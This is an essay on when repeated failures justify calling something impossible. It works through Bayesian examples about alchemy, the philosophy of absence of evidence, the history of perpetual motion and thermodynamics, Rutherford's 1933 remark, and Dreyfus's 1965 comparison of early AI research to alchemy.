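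- Transmutation is impossible by any means: 0.2.
- It is possible by the means people have tried, which succeed in 1 percent of trials: 0.5.
- It is possible, but only by untried means: 0.3.

These numbers are only for illustration. If transmutation is impossible, 300 failures are certain. They are equally certain if only untried means would work, since none of the 300 trials used those means. If the tried means work 1 percent of the time, the probability of 300 failures is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. The total probability of the evidence is then

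0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.049 + 0.3 × 1 ≈ 0.525

Dividing each of the three products by this total gives the posterior probabilities. The table also shows the results for other numbers of failures.

| Failures | Impossible by any means | Possible by the means tried | Possible only by untried means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 300 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.00004 | 0.60 |

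The failures are strong evidence against the hypothesis that the tried means can work, lowering its probability from a half to about a twentieth. The lost probability is split between the other two hypotheses, that only untried means can work and that the goal is impossible, in proportion to their priors. The untried-means hypothesis therefore gains more than impossibility does, and the ratio of impossibility to untried means stays at 2 to 3 however many failures there are.

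The probability that some method could make gold falls from 0.80 to 0.62, and further failures cannot bring it below 0.60. To change the ratio of 2 to 3, this person would need evidence that is more likely under one of the two hypotheses than the other. A theory that explained the failures and also covered untried methods could provide such evidence.

### When 300 trials count as fewer

The example assumes that the trials are independent and that somebody would notice a success. Neither was generally true of alchemy.

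Suppose an alchemist buys his ingredients in ten lots and makes 30 trials with each, and whether a trial works depends entirely on the lot. His 300 trials then count as only ten independent ones. If one lot in a hundred would work, the probability that all ten fail is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. In the example, this lowers the probability that the tried means can work only from 0.50 to 0.47. Boerhaave's repeated distillations of one lot of mercury are an extreme case. Laplace's sunrises have the same weakness. John Norton, a philosopher of science, notes that Laplace assumed they were independent, but anything that stopped the sun from rising one day might well stop it the next.

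All the trials may also share one flaw. Principe could have repeated the recipe for antimony glass with pure ore hundreds of times without success, because it needed silica that the text does not mention. Let s be the probability that some such flaw would make every trial fail even though the method is sound. The probability of n failures under the tried-means hypothesis is then

s + (1 − s)(1 − p)ⁿ

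However large n gets, this never falls below s. If s is 0.2 in the example, the probability that the tried means can work is still 0.19 after 300 failures, and more trials would never bring it below one sixth. To reduce it further, somebody has to change the ingredients or the apparatus, or find the flaw.

Detection matters in a similar way. If people would notice a success only with probability d, they observe successes at a rate of p × d, not p. The rule of three then limits p × d to 3/n, so p could be as high as 3/(n × d). If people would notice one success in ten, 300 failures show only that the success rate is below about 10 percent. With a true rate of 1 percent and d = 0.1, the probability of seeing no success in 300 trials is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 0.74, and the probability that the tried means can work is still 0.43. For the slow decay of uranium on chemists' shelves, d was practically zero.

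These corrections only weaken the evidence against the methods already tried. If the goal is impossible, or achievable only by untried methods, every attempt so far was certain to fail. The failures therefore leave the odds of impossibility against untried methods at 2 to 3.

### Absence of evidence

Philosophers have discussed this problem through the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, Elliott Sober (2009) argues that the slogan is literally false. He relies on the law of likelihood, according to which evidence favors whichever hypothesis makes it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. His main example is the search for a fossil intermediate in form between two living species. Finding one is more probable if the species have a common ancestor than if they don't. The probabilities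 of finding and not finding one add up to 1, so not finding one is less probable if they have a common ancestor, and therefore counts to some degree against common ancestry.

Sober thinks the slogan is partly right, because such evidence is often very weak. Suppose an expedition has a 1 percent chance of finding a fossil of some animal if the animal existed, and no chance if it did not. The probability of finding nothing is then 0.99 if the animal existed and 1 if it did not, a ratio of only about 1.01. But weak evidence adds up if the searches are independent. After 300 such failed expeditions, the ratio is about 20, the same as the ratio against the tried means in the gold example.

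Michael Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, calls the mathematical fact behind Sober's argument the "risk principle". An experiment that could confirm a hypothesis must also be able to disconfirm it. By the same reasoning, if success is equally likely under two hypotheses, so is failure, and neither result can favor one over the other. A furnace had no chance of making gold if transmutation is impossible, and none if only untried means would work, so its failure leaves the ratio of 2 to 3 between these hypotheses unchanged. Sober also discusses the astronomer Arthur Eddington's example of a fishing net that cannot hold small fish. Someone who catches only large fish with it has learned nothing about whether the lake contains small ones.

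Strevens instead proposes that the slogan means absence of evidence is not *objective* evidence of absence. By objective evidence he means evidence whose strength scientists can agree on. If an expedition finds the fossil, everyone agrees that the animal existed, since the find would otherwise have been impossible. If it finds nothing, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the expedition was to succeed. That likelihood depends on where the animal lived, how often its remains fossilized and whether the expedition dug in the right place, all of which scientists may reasonably disagree about. They can agree that the failure is evidence against the animal's existence and still not know whether to conclude that it never existed or that "we have not looked nearly hard enough".

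The gold example has the same problem. Three hundred failures are about 20 times as likely if making gold is impossible as if the methods tried work 1 percent of the time. But if those methods work only once in a thousand trials, the ratio is about 1.35, and nobody in the seventeenth century could have said which rate to test.

Strevens interprets the slogan without defending it. If only objective evidence counts in science, no amount of failed searching is scientific evidence that something doesn't exist unless the searchers have looked everywhere. He calls this "a rather extreme doctrine". It does seem too extreme, because scientists who disagree about the success rate can still agree on a conditional conclusion. Anyone who accepts that the 300 trials were independent, and that somebody would have noticed a success, must also accept that they are strong evidence against every rate above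 1 percent. The rule of three gives this limit without any prior.

Matthew Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the probabilistic approach on other grounds. Scientists who study the distant past often argue from what they have not found, even when they had little chance of finding it. Brewer thinks this is justified because it helps them investigate the other assumptions behind a hypothesis. Principe's failures with antimony glass were useful in a similar way, since they led him to the missing silica. This usefulness is a good reason to take failures seriously in research, but it doesn't make the hypothesis less probable.

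### Where does the 0.3 come from?

A critic could object to the gold example that nobody can sensibly assign a probability to methods nobody has thought of, and that the result mostly reflects the opinions people start with. Suppose one person gives impossibility a prior of 0.49 and untried means 0.01, while another reverses these numbers. Both give the tried means 0.5. After the same 300 failures, the first person's probability that transmutation is impossible is 0.93, and the second person's is 0.02.

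Laplace's method of treating all the possibilities as equally likely doesn't help, because the answer depends on how a person divides them up. If the person counts untried means as one possibility out of three, their probability is one third. If the person lists electrical, mechanical and completely unknown means separately, their combined probability is three fifths. Zabell describes many such puzzles and concludes that possibilities are equally probable only when people judge them to be. The economist John Maynard Keynes asked whether someone who knows no Arabic should give every statement in Arabic a probability of one half.

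The best reply is that 0.3 is a judgment, but so is leaving untried means out of the calculation. The second judgment is worse because it amounts to giving those means a prior of zero, which no later evidence can raise. Anyone who took Haldane's 99.7 percent as the probability that gold-making is impossible by any means would make this mistake. With a prior of zero, even Rutherford's results could not have made nuclear transmutation more probable.

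There is no neutral prior to fall back on either, even for much simpler questions. Winkler and colleagues show that for the 167 patients, priors that statisticians regard as uninformative give upper limits on the risk ranging from almost zero to 1.8 percent. They recommend being "candid" instead, which means building the prior from what people know. Anyone who disagrees can then see which assumption to dispute. For the contrast agent, they start from the old agent's risk of 0.15 percent and suppose a 95 percent chance that the new risk is below 0.75 percent. After the 167 patients, their estimate of the risk falls to 0.022 percent, with an upper limit of 0.11 percent.

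People know much less about untried methods than about contrast agents, but they know something. By the end of 1808, chemists knew that Davy's battery had decomposed several substances that no furnace ever had. A chemist who gave untried methods a one-in-a-million chance of working would have had trouble explaining this. A few striking cases can't show whether the right probability is 0.1 or 0.5, and people remember successes like Davy's better than the substances that no new instrument ever broke down. But even without the exact number, the chemist could see that another 300 failures with a furnace would not change the odds between the task being impossible and its needing an untried method.

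## Why has perpetual motion stayed impossible when transmutation did not?

Inventors have tried to build perpetual-motion machines for about as long as Europeans tried to make gold. Such a machine, as meant here, would do useful work forever without fuel, wind, falling water or any other source of energy. In the twelfth century the Indian astronomer Bhāskara II proposed a wheel with weights on its rim that would shift as it turned, so that one side always outweighed the other. The wheel fails because lifting each weight back to its starting height takes as much energy as the weight released on the way down.

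The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz told an audience in Königsberg in 1854 that perpetual motion had been a new philosopher's stone. Work is worth money, so a machine that produced work from nothing would have produced money from nothing. Many people kept looking for such a machine. American Heritage's *Why Won't They Work?* counts nearly 600 applications to the British Patent Office between 1855 and 1903, and *Perpetual Motion*, by Verance and Dircks, describes a wide range of devices and explains why they failed.

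There were also false positives. On 12 November 1717, the clockmaker Johann Bessler set a 12-foot wheel turning in a room that guards then locked. Pomeroy writes in *The Impossible History of Perpetual Motion* that the wheel was still turning two weeks later, and that the guards resealed the room for another 39 days. Willem 's Gravesande, a Leiden physicist and colleague of Boerhaave, examined the outside of the wheel in 1721 and found no sign of a trick. A maid later testified that people had turned it from the next room, but nobody ever proved how it worked.

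Other inventors fooled themselves. During the First World War, Garabed Giragossian persuaded the United States Congress to take an interest in a heavy flywheel. Keeping it turning took only a twentieth of a horsepower, while stopping it took ten horsepower. Invention & Technology's *The Perpetual Search For Perpetual Motion* explains that the wheel stored energy gradually and released it when it was stopped quickly. Ten horsepower for one second is the same amount of energy as a twentieth of a horsepower for 200 seconds. Giragossian mistook this stored energy for new energy, much as Miethe mistook gold that was already in his mercury lamps for gold he had made.

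In 1720 the records of perpetual motion and transmutation would have been hard to tell apart. Both contained centuries of failures, a few frauds, and at least one reported success that a respected scientist took seriously.

### A chain that stays still

One difference was that people had already begun to derive other results from the impossibility of perpetual motion. In *On the Principle of the Conservation of Energy*, the physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach traces this practice to Simon Stevin, a Flemish engineer who died in 1620.

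Stevin imagined a triangular block with one sloping face twice as long as the other, and a closed loop of fourteen equal balls hanging over it. Four balls lay on the long slope, two lay on the short one, and the other eight hung underneath in a symmetrical curve. If the four balls outweighed the two, the chain would begin to slide. Each ball would take the place of the next, leaving the arrangement unchanged, so the chain would have to slide forever. Stevin said this was false, so the chain must stay still. The hanging balls pull equally on both sides, so he could ignore them and conclude that the four balls on the long slope balance the two on the short one.

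In general, the force needed to hold a weight W on a smooth slope of length L and height h is

F = W × h / L

Anyone with a pulley and some weights can check this. Stevin used the same kind of argument for water. If a portion of still water sank, the water that took its place would sink for the same reason, and the water would circulate forever. He called this absurd and derived the basic laws of fluids at rest from its impossibility.

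Mach adds the correction that a frictionless chain could slide around at a constant speed forever without breaking any law. But a chain cannot speed up by itself or keep moving against friction.

In the seventeenth century, Christiaan Huygens made a similar assumption in his theory of the pendulum, that a group of falling weights cannot raise its own center of gravity above where it started. He wrote that if the builders of perpetual-motion machines understood this, they would see that perpetual motion was impossible "by mechanical means". Mach suspects that Huygens chose these words to allow for perpetual motion that was not mechanical. If so, Huygens ruled out only certain methods, as Dumas did for transmutation in 1859.

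The record of failed machines probably encouraged these men, but none of them argued from a count of failures. Mach says the conviction that perpetual motion is impossible is older than mechanics and helped people develop mechanics. He traces the conviction partly to experience and partly to logic. The logical part is that if one set of conditions completely determines another, restoring the first restores the second, so a machine that returns to its starting point cannot have left a lasting gain. He admits that this argument is circular, since it assumes the regularity it is supposed to establish.

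### The Academy stops looking

On 3 May 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences voted to stop examining attempts to square the circle. Its published notice also covered perpetual-motion machines and two other geometrical problems, trisecting an angle and doubling a cube. All three geometrical problems must be solved with only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. Squaring a circle, for instance, means constructing a square with exactly the same area.

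The occasion was a paper by La Frainaye, a valet of the Duke of Orléans, who thought that the square root of a number is an eighth of it. Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, reports that the Academy had received more than 300 papers on squaring the circle since 1686. Its members had long been privately sure that it was impossible. They wrote in 1701 that geometers would have agreed on this long ago if they had been willing to accept strong probability without proof.

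The Academy still had no proof in 1775. It cited arguments by James Gregory and Isaac Newton about a related problem, but its other reasons concerned the people who sent in papers. Seventy years of criticism had convinced almost none of them, many believed a false rumor about a prize, and some had ruined their families. Jacob thinks the Academy exaggerated, since only about ten of some 150 authors behaved unreasonably. For perpetual motion, the Academy argued from mechanics that a force can only produce an effect equal to its cause. *Perpetual Movement*, an early *Encyclopaedia Britannica* entry, mentions the failed attempts but likewise bases its verdict on "the principles of mechanics."

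Refusing to examine perpetual motion machines saved the academy time, but it also meant the academy would miss any that worked. The American government eventually adopted a better rule, asking anyone who applied for a patent on perpetual motion to include a working model.

Mathematicians later proved that the Academy was right about the geometry. Pierre Wantzel showed in 1837 that nobody can trisect every angle or double a cube with the permitted tools, and Ferdinand Lindemann proved in 1882 that squaring the circle is also impossible with them. These proofs cover attempts that nobody has made yet, because the rules of the problem list every permitted step. They don't apply to other tools. Lipton (2009), in *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?*, points out that a ruler with two marks on it is enough to trisect an angle. He argues that such a proof is only as strong as its assumptions about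 what people are allowed to do.

Nobody can list everything nature allows, so ruling out every method of perpetual motion required something other than a mathematical proof.

### Carnot's two engines

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot extended the premise to heat. He anticipated the objection that perpetual motion might be impossible for purely mechanical devices but possible with heat or electricity. He replied that heat and electricity must themselves be motions of bodies and obey the same laws.

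He then considered an ideal engine that takes heat from something hot, does work, and gives off heat to something cold. The engine is reversible, so the same amount of work will drive it backwards and return the heat to its source. Suppose that engine A does work W with a given amount of heat, and engine B does more, W + w, with the same amount. If B runs forwards and uses W of its output to run A backwards, the heat returns to where it started and work w is left over in every cycle. That would be perpetual motion, so all reversible engines working between the same two temperatures must do the same amount of work with the same amount of heat, whether they use steam, air or anything else.

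Carnot believed that heat is a substance that no engine uses up. In the 1840s Julius Robert Mayer and James Joule showed that an engine does use up heat when it does work, which left a gap in his argument. The surplus work w might now come from heat drawn out of the cold body, so the machine would not be creating work from nothing. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) repaired the argument in 1850 and 1851 by adding a second prohibition. They assumed that no machine can run in a cycle whose only effect is to turn heat from a single source into work. A ship that powered itself by cooling the sea would break this rule without creating any energy.

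Physicists now call these prohibitions the first and second laws of thermodynamics. With both in place, the largest share of heat that an engine can convert into work is

(T₁ − T₂) / T₁

where T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures of the hot and cold bodies on the absolute scale. An engine that takes in heat at 100 °C and gives it off at 20 °C can convert at most 80/373 of it, or about 21 percent.

Engineers could test this limit on any engine. Other predictions were much more surprising. In 1849 William's brother James Thomson imagined an engine that worked by freezing water, which expands as it turns to ice. The engine would have allowed perpetual motion unless water's freezing point fell by 0.0075 °C for every additional atmosphere of pressure. William measured the effect soon afterwards and found almost exactly this value.

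Helmholtz described how people went from asking how to use the forces of nature to make a perpetual motion machine to asking, if perpetual motion is impossible, "what are the relations which must subsist between natural forces?" He had worked out an answer in 1847 in *On the Conservation of Force*. Starting from the idea that matter can change only by moving, he concluded that energy changes form but its total stays the same.

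Experimenters could check this conclusion numerically. Mayer calculated in 1842 that warming a kilogram of water by one degree takes as much energy as lifting 365 kilograms by one meter. Joule spent years measuring the same quantity in different ways and arrived at 425, close to the modern figure of 427. If some of these processes could create even a little energy, there would have been no reason to expect the different methods to agree.

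### Postulates of impotence

The mathematician Edmund Whittaker called principles like these "postulates of impotence". *No-way physics* (Crease, 2007) quotes his description of such a postulate as a conviction that all attempts to do something, "however made, are bound to fail". Whittaker said this conviction is not the direct result of any finite number of experiments. He thought physicists could deduce all of thermodynamics from its postulates, as Euclid deduced geometry from his axioms. Museo Galileo's *The end of perpetual motion?* also notes that thermodynamics started from the impossibility of perpetual motion as an axiom and did not prove it.

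A postulate of impotence can be false, like any axiom, so physicists support it by testing its consequences. A failed wheel is evidence only about that wheel, but Thomson's measurement of the freezing point tested the general rule, using a phenomenon in which no inventor had looked for perpetual motion.

Chemists also had a theory with many successful predictions, but the combining proportions that Dalton predicted would be the same even if atoms had parts. His successes therefore did not support the claim that atoms can never change. Lavoisier's provisional definition of an element did not support it either.

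The successes of thermodynamics before 1896 had a similar weakness. They supported the conservation of energy in heat, electricity, chemistry and mechanics, but energy might still have appeared from nothing in some process nobody had examined. Radioactivity was one such unexamined process. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that a gram of radium gives off about 100 calories of heat an hour, apparently without end, and some scientists wondered whether this violated conservation of energy. Radioactivity had already refuted the claim that elements never change, but conservation of energy survived because the heat came from energy stored in the nucleus, and that supply runs down.

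A more serious test came from beta decay, in which a nucleus emits an electron. Nuclei of one kind all change into the same product, so each electron should carry off the same energy. But the energies vary, and most are too low. Niels Bohr was willing to give up the conservation of energy inside the nucleus. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed instead that an undetected particle carried away the rest.

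When energy seems to be missing and physicists propose a new kind to account for it, the proposal can be tested. In 1956 Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected Pauli's particle, the neutrino, by its collisions in tanks of water next to a nuclear reactor. Without such tests, a skeptic could fairly object that physicists save the law by inventing new kinds of energy whenever the totals don't match. Henri Poincaré had raised this worry in 1902, when he wrote that the law might mean only that something stays constant.

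In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved a theorem that gives a deeper explanation. For a very wide class of physical theories, energy is conserved if the laws are the same at every time. This covers even undiscovered forces, provided that the laws governing them don't change over time. An expanding universe as a whole doesn't meet the condition, and physicists have no generally accepted way to define its total energy, but nobody knows how to use this to build a perpetual motion machine.

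The second law has a different kind of support, based on probability. Heat is the random motion of molecules, and by chance they could move in a way that let a machine gain work from them. For a hundred gas molecules in a box, the probability that all of them are in the left half at a given moment is about one in 10³⁰, and for the molecules in a thimble it is far smaller. Museo Galileo compares the odds to those of a monkey typing *War and Peace*. A machine that violates the second law is therefore impossible in a slightly weaker sense than one that creates energy.

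Crease points out that serious physicists have tried to find loopholes in these laws, and that their attempts clarified them. In the best known, a thought experiment by Maxwell, a tiny being opens and shuts a door between two chambers of gas, letting only fast molecules through one way, so that one side grows hot without any work. In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard argued that getting the information the being uses about the molecules must produce entropy. Later physicists attributed this entropy to erasing the being's memory, and when it is included, the second law holds.

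### What could justify such a conviction?

John Norton, whose criticism of Laplace's sunrise came up earlier, argues in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003) that whether past cases justify a conclusion about future ones depends on facts about the particular subject, not on a general rule. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, a chemist can conclude that all of them do, because samples of an element generally share their melting point. An argument of the same form fails for a few samples of wax that melt at 91 °C, because "wax" is a name for various mixtures.

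Norton's theory fits the history of transmutation well. Chemists knew that reactions only rearrange atoms, which justified a conclusion only about chemical reactions. Energy is conserved in every kind of process, so the conclusion that perpetual motion is impossible applies to all of them. But people have to know such facts before they can rely on them, and they learn them from other inductions. Norton accepts this and compares the result to an arch, whose stones hold one another up. Maxwell, however, also thought he had a suitable fact, the perfect uniformity of atoms. We can use Norton's theory to identify what Maxwell needed, but Maxwell could not have used it to discover that his fact was too weak.

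Kyle Stanford explains why scientists have trouble noticing such mistakes while making them. Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, and in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) he argues that they have repeatedly failed to think of the rival that later replaced it. His main examples are nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Maxwell's failure to consider sudden changes in atoms is another example.

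Stanford's argument should also make us doubt the conservation of energy, but it is less convincing there. Physicists abandoned the theories behind the ban on perpetual-motion machines one after another: first Carnot's heat substance, then the idea that everything is mechanical motion, then the separation of mass from energy. They had not thought of any of the replacements in advance. The ban needed repairs but survived each time, because it had never depended on one theory of heat or matter. Mach had already noticed that Carnot's mistaken view of heat made no difference to his main result.

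Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger are more optimistic in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015). They prove, under fairly weak assumptions, that a theory becomes more probable when scientists look hard for an alternative and find none. The search is more likely to fail if few or no alternatives exist, and a theory with few rivals is more likely to be true.

How much a failed search for rivals supports a theory depends on how good scientists are at finding them. Suppose there is an even chance that a theory has no rival, and that if a rival exists, scientists miss it with probability f. If they find nothing, the probability that there is no rival is 1/(1 + f). This is 0.83 if they miss one rival in five, but only 0.53 if they miss nine in ten, barely above the original 0.5. Stanford's examples suggest that f is often large.

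The argument also doesn't fit either case very closely. Chemists had alternatives to permanent atoms, proposed by Prout, Dumas and others, but lost interest in them without refuting the general idea. Physicists also had alternatives to the conservation of energy. In 1924 Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed that energy is conserved only on average in collisions between light and electrons. Experimenters in Berlin and Chicago tested this within a year and found that it was wrong, which is better evidence for conservation than a failure to think of alternatives would have been.

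### Rutherford's moonshine

The opposite error is to call something impossible when it only needs a new method. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke addressed this error in his first law, in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). When a distinguished but elderly scientist says that something is possible, he is almost certainly right, but when he says that it is impossible, "he is very probably wrong". Rutherford was one of Clarke's examples.

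On 11 September 1933 Rutherford told the British Association in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". His reasoning was sound for the method he knew best. Cockcroft and Walton's machine used far more energy than its few successful collisions released, and nobody has ever obtained useful power this way. Rutherford may have meant to rule out little more than that method. The historian John Jenkin has pointed out that Rutherford privately advised Maurice Hankey, a senior British official, that nuclear research might one day matter for defense.

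Szilard was in London when he read a newspaper report of the speech. He later recalled that it annoyed him, and that he was crossing a street when he realized neutrons could get around the problem, because nuclei do not repel them. The neutron had been discovered in Rutherford's laboratory only a year and a half earlier. Szilard saw that if he could find an element whose nucleus emits two neutrons when it absorbs one, those two could split two more nuclei, and so on. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ reactions, roughly one for every atom in half a kilogram of uranium.

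Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, tells this story in *Human Compatible* (2019) to warn against relying on experts who say AI will never match human intelligence. He stresses that less than 24 hours passed between Rutherford's speech and Szilard's idea. Szilard did have the idea that quickly, but he didn't know which element would work. He applied for a patent in 1934, tested the wrong elements, and had almost given up by the end of 1938, when chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium splits. The first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, nine years after the speech.

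The story is good evidence that an eminent scientist's dismissal can be wrong, but weak evidence of how often this happens, because Clarke and Russell chose it for its ending. Judging how reliable these verdicts are requires counting the ones that held too. The Paris Academy turned away hundreds of circle-squarers, and patent offices turned away hundreds of inventors of perpetual motion machines. In every known case they were right. But counting each rejection separately would overstate how reliable such verdicts are, since the rejections all apply the same few verdicts. Some examples on the usual lists of mistaken dismissals are also doubtful. Lipton mentions the famous statement attributed to Lord Kelvin that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible, and says there is some evidence that Kelvin never made it.

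### Five questions

Clarke's law depends on the age and fame of the person who gives the verdict, but Dumas and Maxwell were both eminent, and only Maxwell's verdict was wrong. Asking what a verdict was based on is more useful. The table compares three verdicts on five questions.

| | Chemists cannot transmute metals (Dumas, 1859) | Nobody can build a perpetual-motion machine (today) | Atoms will not supply power (Rutherford, 1933) |
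|---|---|---|---|
| How varied were the means? | Very varied, but all chemical | Mechanical, thermal, electrical, chemical and nuclear | Mostly charged particles fired at targets |
| Would people have noticed a success? | In bulk, but not in traces | Yes, and precise measurements would reveal small gains | Yes |
| What explains the failures? | Reactions rearrange atoms without changing them | Energy is conserved, and heat does not arrange itself | Nuclei are small and repel charged particles |
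| How far does the explanation reach? | To chemical reactions | To every process physicists know, and to new ones under unchanging laws | Not to neutrons |
| What else supports it? | Combining weights, which fit divisible atoms too | Joule's measurements, the freezing point of ice, the neutrino | Measured reaction rates |

Dumas's verdict does well because he limited it to the means that chemists had used. If he had claimed that no force could transmute a metal, the answers in his column would be the same, but the verdict would have failed on the fourth question. Rutherford's remark also fails on that question if he meant it as broadly as the newspapers reported it.

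The question about reach is also the easiest to answer wrongly, because a correct explanation can still depend on an unstated assumption. Lipton recalls an early twentieth-century paper, whose reference he has lost, that used sound physics to argue that no chemical rocket could reach orbit. The argument relied on the rocket's mass staying constant, but a rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel. The *New York Times* made what Lipton considers the same mistake in 1920, when it ridiculed the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard. It printed a correction in 1969, three days before astronauts walked on the Moon.

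## What did Hubert Dreyfus infer from the failures of early AI by comparing it with alchemy?

In the early 1960s, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher there, that computers had made his courses on knowledge and perception obsolete. Dreyfus talked this over with his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. According to *Hubert Dreyfus* (Brey, 2001), RAND then hired Dreyfus to evaluate the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence. Newell and Simon objected to his findings, but RAND published them.

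In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) argued that AI researchers were repeating the alchemists' mistake. He accepted that some machine might be intelligent, since the brain is a physical device. His argument was against digital computers, which all AI researchers were using and which work through discrete steps on exact symbols.

### Simon's predictions and the programs of the time

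Dreyfus starts from a talk that Simon gave in November 1957. Simon said that there were already machines that think, learn and create, and he made four predictions for the next ten years:

- A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
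- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about such programs.

Eight years later, Dreyfus compared these predictions with what programs could do. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos had written a program that played legal chess on a smaller board and could beat a beginner. Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw announced a more elaborate program in 1958, but in October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. Dreyfus wrote that no program could yet play even amateur chess.

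Problem-solving programs had also started well. In 1957 the Logic Theorist, written by the same three men, proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work on logic. Two years later, their General Problem Solver could solve puzzles such as getting missionaries and cannibals safely across a river. But by the end of 1962 Newell admitted that most of the difficulties in organizing such programs were still partly or wholly unsolved.

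Some of the praise was also mistaken. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby wrote that a geometry program had found a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for two thousand years. The program had found a proof that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, but Dreyfus traced the first announcement of that proof to Pappus, around the year 300.

Machine translation was the most expensive disappointment. After Anthony Oettinger made the first mechanical dictionary in 1954, many researchers thought a working system was close, and five government agencies spent about 16 million dollars on the research over the next ten years. In 1963 Oettinger concluded that the outlook for high-quality automatic translation was grim. Pattern recognition had no easy early successes. In 1957 one researcher promised a machine within about two years that would read a whole page at a glance, but nobody had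 one in 1965.

Dreyfus considered two explanations for the slowdown. Progress might be getting harder, as it gets harder to accelerate something that is already near the speed of light. Or the researchers might be like a man climbing a tree to reach the moon, who makes measurable progress with every branch but will never get there by climbing. It was impossible to tell from the record alone which explanation was right, because early success followed by difficulty is consistent with both.

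### What people do that the programs did not

Dreyfus therefore offered a theory of why the programs failed. He thought that people process information in three ways that the programs lacked.

He called one of these fringe consciousness. A chess player whom Newell and Simon had asked to think aloud first noticed that one of his opponent's rooks was undefended, and then worked through possible moves. Newell and Simon assumed that he had searched for the rook unconsciously. Dreyfus replied that the player's vague awareness of the whole board had drawn his attention there, and asked why someone who could search so well unconsciously would switch to a slow conscious search at that point.

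People also distinguish what is essential in a problem from what is not. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a program that planned its proofs by ignoring unimportant details, but they had first sorted its twelve logical operations themselves, eight as essential and four as inessential. Dreyfus thought this sorting was the intelligent part of the work.

Finally, people tolerate ambiguity and make a meaning only as exact as the situation requires. "Stand near me" means something different to a child in a crowd than to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, for whom it could mean a mile away. Dreyfus borrowed another example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation. In a story about a boy looking for his toy box, the sentence "The box was in the pen" must refer to a playpen, because a box doesn't fit into a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program would let a computer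 work this out, because people know a practically endless number of such facts.

The theory explained which tasks had gone well. Computers could handle rote association, as well as tic-tac-toe and simple logic, where the rules are exact and the possibilities manageable. Dreyfus expected little from them in chess, where the possibilities multiply too fast, and nothing in everyday language or ill-defined problems.

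Dreyfus's evidence about how people think was quite good. When Newell and Simon compared their program's steps with those of a person solving the same logic problem, they found five discrepancies. In one, the person went back and corrected an earlier step, and nothing in the program corresponded to this. But even if people don't think like a program, a program might still get the same results in its own way. Dreyfus recognized this and admitted that he could set no limit to how closely clever programming might approximate human results.

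Dreyfus argued that computers could not take in the information that everyday tasks require. Someone betting on a horse might need to know that it is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarreled with the owner, and nobody can list every such fact in advance. A program that decided which facts mattered would need another program to guide it, and so on without end. He also argued that because the meaning of each word depends on the words around it, a computer would have to work out what all the others meant before it could interpret any one of them.

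### The alchemists' mistake

Dreyfus writes at the end that the alchemists had been so successful at distilling mercury from what looked like dirt that, after several hundred fruitless years, they still refused to believe that "on the chemical level one cannot transmute metals". The dirt was presumably cinnabar, an ore that contains mercury. Extracting the metal was a real achievement, but no improvement in the process could have produced gold.

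Dreyfus's comparison is a little unfair to the alchemists, whose confidence also rested on their theory of metals. And he was asking AI researchers to give up much sooner, after about ten years and a few programs.

Dreyfus made the comparison most sharply against Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who had edited a well-known collection of papers on AI. They placed existing programs at the low end of a continuum of intelligence and saw no reason to think that researchers would never reach the human level. They wrote that nobody had ever produced any evidence, argument or proof of an insurmountable hurdle. In a footnote, Dreyfus rewrote the passage as a fifteenth-century alchemist might have written it. He changed the continuum to one of substances and the goal to "the philosopher's stone which can transform any element into any other", but kept, almost word for word, the claim that nobody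 had shown a hurdle.

The parody is an effective objection to treating the lack of an impossibility proof as a reason to continue with the same method. An alchemist could have written the passage sincerely and still spent his life on a hopeless method. But he would have been literally right that no hurdle prevents people from turning one element into another.

Dreyfus ends by pointing out that people did eventually get gold from lead, but only after they gave up the alchemists' approach and reached "the deeper level of the nucleus". (The physicists who made gold in 1941 used mercury, not lead.) Similarly, he thought that major progress in chess and language would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", and that the brain was the only existing example of one. In the meantime, he recommended that people and digital computers work together. For example, he thought a chess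 player who picked out the promising part of the board and left the calculation to a machine would be a formidable opponent.

Dreyfus claimed that intelligence could not be achieved by particular means, as Dumas had claimed about the transmutation of metals. By this he meant digital computers in general, but the failures came from only a few kinds of program. Like the alchemists' failed batches, these failures could not show whether the task was impossible for digital computers or only needed an untried kind of program. His conclusion therefore depended on whether his theory applied to all digital computers.

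### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at the same university, answered with a long and angry memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He complained that when one method failed, Dreyfus concluded that the problem was unsolvable. For example, Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry, although programmers knew much faster ways.

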